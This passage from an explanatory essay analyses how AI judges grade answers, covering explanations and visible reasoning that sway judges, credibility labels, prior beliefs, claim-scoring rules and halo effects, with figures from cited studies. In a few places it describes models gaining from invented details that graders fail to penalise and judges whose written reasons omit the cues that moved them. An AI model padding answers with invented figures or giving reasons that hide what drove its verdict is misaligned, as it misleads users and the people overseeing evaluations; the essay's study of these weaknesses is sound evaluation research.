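Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness. Right answers tend to give stronger impressions than wrong ones, though the two groups overlap, and the judge approves every answer above some bar. The method estimates two quantities:

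- Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. At 0, the judge cannot tell them apart.
- The criterion, written c, is the height of the bar relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means a more lenient judge.

Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

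d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Putting in the average rates gives:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (W) | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected (R) | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The criterion fell by 0.38, while discriminability hardly changed. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge and found that the criterion fell by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in discriminability.

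Most of this effect doesn't show up in accuracy. With plain explanations, the average judge caught about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but approved 9 more of the 84 right ones, so its accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. The share of answers it approved rose from about 66% to 78%, though only 47% of all answers were right. Anyone using these judges to estimate how often a system is correct would overestimate it even without explanations, and by more with them.

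The distinction also affects which remedies can work. A stricter bar can in principle undo a shift in the criterion, but it cannot restore a judge's lost ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A uniform shift should largely cancel out when every answer in a comparison comes with an explanation, but if only one answer has an explanation, it gains an advantage unrelated to whether it is right.

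The added text had to support the particular answer to have this effect, but it did not have to be especially persuasive. Cai and colleagues tried a vague passage about "key visual elements" that never mentioned the answer, and it made the judges slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. The researchers also rewrote explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, flattery and appeals to authority, but on average these worked no better than plain explanations. Techniques that sounded more persuasive had no greater effect than the others.

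Explanations could also overturn confident verdicts. Judges called some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted 36% to 39% of those answers when a plausible explanation was added, and 10% when the vague passage was added.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from being swayed by persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. The explanations would not have changed the verdicts of a judge that strictly compared each answer with its own solution.

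Unlike the average judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although explanations did sway it on a separate set of questions. The effect of instructions also varied by judge. Telling the judge to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

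Most long answers separate the explanation from the answer less neatly than this experiment did. When Cai and colleagues merged the two, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main format. The merged format is closer to what a judge of answer A would face, and that judge would have no picture to check the explanation against.

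### Visible reasoning and the strength of the judge

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge may see that reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave AI judges short answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. The judges had to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so the study counts doubt about a correct answer as an error.

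Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. When it also judged the answers, it approved 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three judges that Tu and colleagues class as strong, approved 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, and its verdicts became more accurate, matching the truth 84.0% of the time instead of 75.8%. They conclude that weak judges are easily swayed, while strong ones can partly use the reasoning as evidence.

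Separating the error rates complicates that conclusion. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without the reasoning and then with it. The rates and d′ follow from the published shares:

| Author of answer and reasoning | Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
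| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% | 2.6 → 0.4 |

Claude's judgments of the Qwen3-8B answers improved because it became stricter about accepting an answer. It was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so being stricter raised its agreement with the truth. The small falls in d′ for the three strong judges may be due to chance, since only 116 answers were right.

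The last two rows show a much worse problem. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, Claude went from accepting about one in eight wrong answers to accepting almost two thirds of them, while also rejecting more of the right ones. It lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and changing its threshold for accepting an answer would not restore it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when it led to a wrong answer. A judge that resists one model's reasoning may therefore be easily misled by another's.

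To test what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues also inserted into the reasoning four true statements that had no bearing on whether the answer was right, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. The statements made the reasoning less coherent. Tu and colleagues call this a loss of fluency, but each sentence still read well.

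GPT-4o's approval rate fell further, to 13.4%, when the researchers made one of the four statements false, but it was higher, at 23.4%, when they made all four false. The judges gave their verdicts immediately, so the study does not show whether reasoning first would have helped them.

### Explanation in place of evidence

People also seem to rely most on explanations when they know least. Explanation and evidence answer different questions. "Moisture escapes through the crust" answers "Why would bread go stale?", while weighing a fresh loaf and a stale one helps answer "How do you know?" Hahn and Tešić's *Argument and Explanation* likewise treats argument and explanation as closely related but distinct.

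Earlier research had shown that people often confuse explanation with evidence. In *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (1995), the psychologists Brem and Rips studied when this happens. In one experiment, participants produced arguments about public issues such as drug abuse and problems in schools. In two others, participants rated the strength of evidence that the researchers gave them. The results suggested that people overestimate the strength of explanations when they don't know enough about the subject.

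The study is old and did not involve AI answers, but its participants were in much the same position as a judge without sources. The drying theory makes sense, and someone who doesn't know that refrigerated bread goes stale faster has nothing else to judge it by.

### Labels and citations

A judge may also rely on where an answer seems to come from. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six AI judges choose between two answers and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs from the Reddit forum ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of creative texts. The researchers kept the answers the same but added an invented label below each, such as one saying that "a human expert in the field" had written it, and then swapped the labels.

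On the ELI5 questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as of unknown origin than when the labels were swapped. With the label "human" instead of "expert", the difference was 7 points. GPT-4o's reasons for its choices never included an answer's origin.

With only 100 pairs, some of these differences could be noise. Labels giving the writer's gender moved choices by up to 6 points with no consistent direction, so a 7-point shift is not much for one judge. The 18-point shift and the effect of dates are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points in favour of answers labelled as written in 2025 rather than 1950, again without any mention of the date.

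Judges that mentioned a label in their reasons were still swayed by it. On ELI5, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, yet their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. A judge's written reasons are therefore poor evidence of which cues affected its verdict.

AI judges can still be swayed when they have access to evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database to check whether 200 rows had moved to a new system. The judge confirmed that all of them had, but it failed the run when its input also included a false warning credited to an "expert". Without the warning, the same judge passed the run. This single illustrative case shows that such deference is possible, but not how common it is.

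Citations can make an answer seem credible even if nobody opens them. Oliveira and colleagues had three evaluators, all academics on the research team, grade answers from four chatbots over three rounds. In the second round, the evaluators tended to judge credibility by the number of sources rather than by whether the sources were real or relevant. Some answers received good ratings even though their references were poor or would not open, and some answers with sound references received bad ratings.

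The study did not vary the number of citations while keeping the text the same, so it cannot separate the effect of citations from the effect of length. The evaluators also liked long, detailed answers, and answers could differ widely in length. On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386. Because the study had only three evaluators, the finding is best read as a description of how these people worked.

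### Prior belief

A judge's rating of an answer can depend partly on whether the judge already believes its conclusion. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to rate how persuasive short arguments were, from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence offers any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. All 15 models showed this bias, with average gaps of up to 3.4 points between claims and their negations.

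The second claim might have scored higher because it is true. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating for the bare statement "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on 836 critical documents produced the opposite bias, raising the rating for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. No facts about Anvik exist, so greater accuracy cannot explain the changes. These are individual cases, and the average shifts were smaller, between about 1 and 1.7 points.

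A judge without sources has to rely on belief to decide whether a claim is true, but it should not rate the argument more highly because it believes the claim. In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model noted that the argument lacked evidence and gave it a high score anyway, often because the claim was generally accepted. Telling models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed did not remove the bias. A judge who believes the drying theory could similarly rate answer A as well supported when the only support is the judge's own belief.

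People are also influenced by their background beliefs when they evaluate arguments, according to a study in the journal *Cognition* covered in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

### When confidence and explanation are honest signals

A judge with no other evidence should arguably give some weight to confident wording and explanations. People who know a subject often speak more firmly about it, and a right answer is usually easier to explain than a wrong one.

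Whether that is true depends on how often the cue accompanies right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If 80% of a writer's right answers sound confident but only 40% of the wrong ones do, then hearing a confident answer should raise the judge's estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the writer sounds confident every time, the estimate should stay at 50%. In general:

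odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue) / (share of wrong answers with the cue)

In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, every answer came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong, so judges could not infer anything from the presence of an explanation. Its content could still have helped them, since a bad explanation might contradict the picture. If the judges had used that content well, they should have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, they did not clearly improve, but they accepted more answers.

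The judges did not know that every answer would have an explanation, and a habit of trusting explanations might serve them better elsewhere. But some of the explanations, as in the study by Tu and colleagues, were reasoning that the generator had produced along with its answer, not text specially written to deceive. AI models can easily write such text for almost any conclusion. If training rewards confident, well-explained answers, wrong answers will also become confident and well explained, and these features will become a weaker sign that an answer is correct.

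To show that a cue sways a judge, a study must change only the cue and keep the answer's factual content and the judge's evidence fixed. It needs both right and wrong answers whose correctness has been checked independently, because otherwise a rise in approval could mean that the judge got better at recognizing right answers. Explanations add both words and claims, so testing them also requires a comparison text of similar length that does not support the answer. Cai and colleagues met most of these conditions. Marioriyad and colleagues kept the text identical but did not establish which answer in each pair was better. Even so, if a judge reverses its choice when the labels are swapped, one of its two verdicts must be wrong unless the answers are equally good.

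To show that a judge gives the cue too much weight, researchers also need to measure how often the cue accompanies right and wrong answers in ordinary use. The result will differ between writers and between models. Hosking and colleagues offer a partial example because they estimated both true and perceived error rates. In their sample, answers with a cautious tone had fewer factual errors, so raters who took caution as a sign of error were mistaken.

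## How the main point is weighed against unsupported detail

After assessing each claim in an answer, a judge still has to combine those assessments into a grade. The false explanation in answer A and its invented 40% figure could count equally, or the explanation alone could determine the grade. People rarely follow a fixed rule for this, but automatic scoring methods need one.

### What people reward

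In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts made 260 choices between pairs of answers. When one answer came from an online forum and the other from GPT-3, they preferred GPT-3's 62% of the time on average. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were longest.

In the 50 expert reasons that Xu and colleagues analysed, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow, ahead of factuality. The same was true of WebGPT's raters. Completeness decided the experts' choice 12 times and the raters' choice 6 times. The raters more often decided on conciseness or specific detail, which they could assess without knowing the subject.

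The experts treated side details inconsistently. One marked down an answer about blood clots for wrongly implying that blood thinners break clots up. Another compared two explanations of why people go bald on top and preferred one because it gave two causes, hormones and exposure to the sun. The claim about the sun was doubtful, since the same expert attributed 95% of cases to androgenetic alopecia, an inherited, hormonal form of hair loss.

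Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, looked for such preferences on a much larger scale. They gathered 1.3 million human choices between long answers, including those that Xu and colleagues had compiled. From these they drew a sample of about 5,000 pairs, scored each answer on nine criteria, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences in scores. It gave the criteria these weights:

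| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

A one-point lead on a criterion multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by e to the power of that criterion's weight. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-point lead in coherence raises the chance of being chosen from 50% to about 64%, while the same lead in factuality raises it to 51%. The model predicted 68.3% of the choices in a held-out test set, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) predicted between 68.3% and 69.4%.

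About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counted as preferred if it had a higher score than one posted earlier. Voters, like the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, may not have noticed the errors, so their preferences don't show that people hardly care about truth. Votes are also a rough measure of quality. When Xu and colleagues paired two human answers to the same question, their experts chose the one with more votes only 62% of the time.

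The scores are also imperfect. A small AI model checked the facts, and mistakes in its scores would pull the weight for factuality towards zero. AI models also scored coherence, completeness and relevance, which probably overlap. A regression can divide credit between overlapping criteria almost arbitrarily, so the negative weight for relevance does not mean people prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers scored well on relevance but readers disliked them.

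Instructions can direct judges towards content. The annotation guide in *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for judges of long answers, tells annotators to start by listing the key information in a reference answer, including whatever directly answers the question, and not to treat fluency as a main criterion.

### Turning claim verdicts into one score

In two more invented answers about bread, answer C says that bread goes stale mainly because it dries out, then adds nine correct facts about flour, yeast and baking. Answer D says that the main cause is starch turning back into crystals. It adds that refrigeration speeds this up, that reheating partly reverses it, and that a loaf loses 40% of its water in a day. If the judge knows enough food science to check everything except the 40% figure, 9 of the 10 claims in answer C are supported, but its main point is false. Answer D's main point is right,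 and 3 of its 4 claims are supported.

The simplest rule scores an answer by the share of its claims that are supported. FActScore, a 2023 method that many later ones build on, scores biographies this way. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to sentences, giving each answer a factuality score of 1 minus the share of its sentences in which an expert marked a factual error. A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any claim is false.

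Neither rule rewards an answer for saying enough. An answer consisting of one true sentence would get full marks under both. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, therefore use a score called F1@K, which they took from an earlier method named SAFE. Let S be the number of supported claims, N the total number of claims, and K the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. Then:

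precision P = S / N

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested on that kind of task. If answers C and D were the only responses, K would be 7, the median of 10 and 4. Answer C would have P = 0.9 and R = 1, for a score of 0.95. Answer D would have P = 0.75 and R = 3/7, for a score of 0.55.

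Under a core-first rule, the grader first checks whether the core content is right. If it isn't, the answer fails, so side details only affect the grades of answers that pass this check.

| Rule | Answer C (drying) | Answer D (starch) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 90% | 75% |
| F1@K with K = 7 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Fail on any false claim | Fail | Pass, unless the 40% figure turns out to be false |
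| Core content first | Fail | Pass |

The first two rules favor the answer that gets the question wrong. Changing K does not help, because answer C has more supported claims and a higher share of its claims are supported. The choice of K does change answer D's score, which would be 0.86 with K = 3. If the other models became wordier, K would rise and answer D's score would fall, even though the answer had not changed. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. K is used because, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain.

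Counting claims also favors answers that split easily into many claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home, into four overlapping claims, including that it is a place. If an answer contains one true statement and one false one, 50% of its claims are true. If the method splits the true statement into four claims, that figure rises to 80%. Song and colleagues' own method extracts only verifiable claims and tries to avoid such overlaps.

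A less drastic change than a core-first rule is to count the main point w times as much as each side detail. Answer C then scores 9/(9 + w) and answer D scores (2 + w)/(3 + w), so answer D leads only if w is more than about 2.2. Double weight leaves answer C ahead by 82% to 80%, while triple weight puts answer D ahead by 83% to 75%. The more correct background an answer contains, the more weight its main point needs, so no fixed weight is enough for every length.

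### Vital and okay

Any rule that treats an answer's main point separately needs a way to identify it. The best-established method comes from TREC, a series of search system evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. Since 2003, some TREC assessors have divided the content of a good answer into "nuggets", facts that an answer either includes or does not. "Vital" nuggets must appear in a good answer, while "okay" nuggets are worth including but not essential.

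In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to automate this work for TREC's 2024 evaluation of systems that search for documents and then write an answer. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. GPT-4o gave the label "vital" to the fact that they captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and "okay" to the fact that the trade led to more slavery within Africa.

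The main TREC score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully includes. In a sample of five nuggets for this question, four were vital and one was okay. The answer under review fully included two of the vital nuggets, partly included one and left one out, so it would score 2/4, or 50%. It also partly included the okay nugget, which doesn't count toward this score. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) includes an alternative score that gives half credit for partial inclusion and half weight to okay nuggets. The answer would then earn 2.75 out of 4.5 points, or 61%.

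These scores measure coverage, so an answer with a high score can still contain errors. TREC assessors mark a nugget as "supported" when the answer merely contains it. An answer could include every vital nugget, add ten invented figures, and still get full marks.

Other methods replace the two labels with a sliding scale. Jafari and colleagues have an AI model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into a weight. Suppose the two ratings count equally. If the starch explanation gets 5 on both and the effect of refrigeration gets 3 and 2, their weights are 1 and 0.375. An answer that gives only the starch explanation covers half of the facts, but its weighted coverage is 1/1.375, or 73%.

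*MAD-Fact* (2025) instead has several AI models write reference answers and gives more weight to facts that appear in more of them. This works well when the models know the subject. But if most of them believed the drying theory, it would count as one of the most important facts about staling.

In the TREC evaluation, human assessors labelled about 60% of nuggets vital, while GPT-4o labelled 66% to 70% vital in its own lists for the same questions. The choice of nuggets matters more for judging one answer than for comparing whole systems. Fully automatic scoring and a partly human process ranked systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means the same order), but the average correlation within individual questions was only 0.49.

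### What happens when only the main point changes

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how well different scores detect an error in an answer's main point. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph answering each of 6,733 questions, then made two altered versions of each answer, removing the most important piece of information from one and falsifying it in the other. In one falsified answer, Geronimo was Sioux rather than Apache.

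GPT-4o also split the answers into claims and labelled each one vital, okay or less important. It based the labels on the question and ignored whether the claim was true, so the false claim "nine" would be vital in an answer about the number of planets. This labelling needs no sources, because a judge can tell which sentence answers the question without knowing whether it is correct.

For questions with a single answer, the average results were:

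| Measure | Original answer | Main point removed | Main point falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Share of vital nuggets covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the main point lowered the overall share by only 6 percentage points, but it lowered the share for vital claims by 24. The answers contained about 22 claims on average, so each claim accounted for about 4.5 points of the overall share. Removing the main point had almost no effect on either share, because both are based only on the claims an answer contains. The coverage score did detect the omission.

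A rule that failed any answer with an unsupported vital claim caught nine in ten of the falsified answers, but it also failed 45% of the originals. Some of those originals may have been wrong, and others may have made true claims that the supplied documents didn't cover. A rule like this can fail many answers even when it ignores side details.

The falsified answers were sometimes easier to catch than natural errors would be. The Geronimo answer called him Sioux but still mentioned the Chiricahua Apache later in the same sentence, so a judge without sources could have noticed the contradiction. A model that made this error on its own would probably have been more consistent.

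Core content is also harder to define for open-ended requests. A biography has no single main point, and GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in the average open-ended answer as vital. Falsifying one of these vital claims lowered the share that were supported by only 7 percentage points. A rule that judges the core content first therefore suits a specific question, such as "Why does bread go stale?", much better than an open-ended request, such as "Tell me about bread".

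### Why longer answers fail more often

When a single false claim is enough to fail an answer, an answer with more claims has more chances to fail. If each of n claims has the same probability p of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, published figures that can test this. Four models answered 3,135 prompts about politics and current events with web search available, and an AI judge checked the claims. The results date from May 2026. The last column applies the formula to the published averages:

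| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11.2% |

About two in five of Claude's answers contained a false claim, although only 4.3% of its claims were false. The choice of rule also changes the ranking. Grok had a lower rate of false claims than Claude, but more of its answers failed, probably because they contained two more claims on average. If Gemini had written 17 claims per answer at its existing error rate, the formula would predict a failure rate of 41% instead of 30%. Length is not the only factor, since ChatGPT made more claims per answer than Gemini but failed about a third as often.

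All four models failed less often than the formula predicts, most likely because errors cluster. If 100 answers contain ten false claims between them, ten answers fail when each error is in a different answer, but only five fail when the errors come in pairs. One misunderstanding of an event will probably lead to several false claims about it. Claude's averages imply roughly 0.73 false claims per answer, or about 1.8 per failed answer. If errors were independent, there would be about 1.4 per failed answer.

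Part of the gap may come from variation in answer length, which lowers the expected failure rate even when errors are independent. If half of Claude's answers had 7 claims and half had 27, the average would still be 17, but the predicted failure rate would fall from 53% to 48%. The published false-claim rate is also an average of each answer's rate, so one error in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer.

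The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose an answer contains 17 true claims and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If those mistakes are independent, the answer has a 29% chance of failing. A judge without sources will usually make mistakes more often than that, so many long answers with no errors would fail under the strict rule.

### Should a right answer be forgiven its unsupported details?

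One argument for leniency is that an answer can still help the person who asked, even if a detail is wrong. Answer D explains why bread goes stale, whether or not the 40% figure is right. Sachdeva and colleagues give a real example in which a forum user explained that countries struggle to build nuclear weapons because the fuel is hard to obtain, and mentioned that uranium is fairly rare. An expert marked the remark about uranium as false, but the main explanation does not depend on it.

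Unsupported details are also often true, or at least not known to be false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from AI responses with Google search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%, leaving the rest undecided. A judge with no search results would have to leave even more undecided. Penalising every unsupported detail would mostly mark answers down for the judge's lack of evidence, and would encourage models to leave out details that readers want.

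One objection to ranking claims by how directly they answer the question is that the most dangerous claim may rank low. If a user asks only which medicine to take, an answer might name the right one but invent the dose. This ranking could put the dose among the side details, even though the user may act on it. A claim's importance therefore also has to depend on what could happen if it is wrong.

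Leniency also rewards models for padding their answers. An invented figure makes an answer look better informed, and if graders don't penalise it, training will favour it.

If errors tend to cluster, a detail the judge knows is false gives a further reason to doubt the rest of the answer, including its main point. The 40% figure should lower a judge's trust in answer D if the judge knows the figure is wrong, but not just because no source is available.

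The core-first rule also has a weakness, because one verdict can decide the whole grade. A judge who believes the drying theory would pass answer C and fail answer D. But a judge with a 70% chance of knowing the real cause would choose answer D 70% of the time under this rule. Under the share rule, the same judge would nearly always choose answer C, because the nine background facts outweigh the judge's belief about staling.

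When a question has a clear main point, the most defensible approach is to judge that point first, then deduct marks for details known to be false, with larger deductions for those that could do harm. Details the judge can't confirm or refute would not affect the score. Answer D would then still pass, and a model would gain nothing by inventing the 40% figure.

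## What goes wrong when support and coherence are scored together

The rules above combine verdicts on claims, but most rubrics also cover how well an answer reads and holds together. Scoring both support and coherence can go wrong in three ways. A single scale can mix the two, a judge's view of one can affect its score for the other, or strong coherence can make up for missing support in the total.

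### One scale for several qualities

VisProve (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that answers questions about scientific documents and marks the passages it relied on. GPT-5.6 Luna graded such answers by comparing each one with a reference answer and giving a single score from 0 to 5 for correctness, completeness and faithfulness together. An answer earned 3 if much of it was right but it had one major error, one major omission or several minor problems.

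Suppose the question is why bread goes stale and whether anything can reverse it. One answer gets both parts right but wrongly adds that a fridge keeps bread fresh. A second explains the role of starch correctly but never mentions reversal. A third covers both parts but gets several small details slightly wrong. Each could score 3, although the first might lead someone to spoil their bread and the second would only leave part of their question unanswered. A developer who saw only the scores would not know whether to work on accuracy or completeness.

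This problem is worst for middle scores. If a grade is the average of three qualities, each scored from 1 to 5, only one combination gives a 5 and one gives a 1, but 19 of the 125 possible combinations give a 3.

Wei and colleagues also had people rate 220 answers from 11 models, and their average rating for each model correlated with the judge's at 0.99. But the people also gave each answer a single rating, so the correlation doesn't help explain what a 3 means.

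A scale can also mix qualities under a name that suggests only one. In a 2023 rubric for answers based on web pages, "correctness" ran from 0 to 3 and covered both how well an answer fitted its question and whether it was factually consistent. A 2 meant the answer basically dealt with the question but had a few mistakes or omissions. The rubric also had a separate yes-or-no item for truthfulness, so a rater could mark an answer down twice for one false claim.

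Two of the four systems in that evaluation had the same truthfulness score, 0.975 out of 1, but their correctness scores were 2.89 and 2.32. The gap probably came mostly from how well they answered the questions. Anyone who saw only the correctness scores might think the lower-scoring system got more facts wrong.

### Separate scales that affect each other

Giving each quality its own scale solves this problem only if people can judge each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues tested this in their study of human feedback by showing some of the crowd workers answers under the wrong prompt, each written by the same model for a different request. Changing the prompt makes an answer irrelevant, but it doesn't make the answer less true or more likely to contradict itself.

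The workers rightly marked these answers down for relevance and for misrepresenting the request. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting were no worse. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though the instructions asked them to judge each criterion separately and explained that a correct but irrelevant answer should still pass on factuality. The instructions also told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other errors.

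The factuality result has another possible explanation. Some prompts asked for product descriptions, and a sentence giving a kettle's capacity may look false when the prompt is about a lamp. The extra self-contradictions are better evidence of a halo effect, because whether an answer contradicts itself does not depend on the prompt.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more detailed test of AI judges. GPT-4 damaged each of 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways, such as misspelling words, swapping sentences or changing facts. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria, with one criterion in each prompt. Human annotators checked a sample to establish which criteria each kind of damage should affect. The judges are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

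The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off for five kinds of damage. For a sense of scale, one version of the criteria ran from 1 to 5.

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | No conflict with the source | No unsupported additions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts changed to conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.09 |
| Unsupported details added to sentences | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.39 |
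| Unsupported text added at the end | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Changing facts lowered the coherence score by 2.91 points, even though the sentences still read well. Swapping sentences, which should have damaged coherence, lowered it by only 0.15. Style also affected the scores for content, since spelling mistakes took 1.22 points off a text's score for whether it conflicted with its source.

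Unsupported additions had much less effect on other scores. Text added at the end lowered the overall score by 0.04, so a model could pad its answers with almost no penalty under this judge. GPT-3.5 did detect the additions when the criterion covered them, but it had the source text for comparison. A judge without sources could not make that comparison, though it could still detect spelling mistakes.

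A stronger judge did not solve the problem. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for grading, did worst at both.

Hu and colleagues also tried several changes to the prompt. Telling the judge to rely only on the stated criterion produced slight, unstable improvements. Asking it to list the relevant problems before scoring, or to check its verdict afterwards, had no generally significant effect. When they left the criterion blank, the damage affected the judge's scores in much the same way, which suggests that the judge was mostly applying its own default standard of quality.

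### Criteria whose scores nearly coincide

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a score for one may partly measure the other. In an extreme case, a rubric with five criteria could produce five nearly identical scores.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied four AI judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Although the prompt told them not to mix the criteria, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93.

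Correlated scores alone do not prove a halo effect, because a strong model may write answers that really are more correct, more complete and better in style. The experiments by Hosking's and Hu's teams avoid this problem by changing one thing and checking whether scores that should stay the same also change.

Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict each overall verdict from the judge's own five scores. The table gives the share of the variation in verdicts that their best formula could not explain:

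| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

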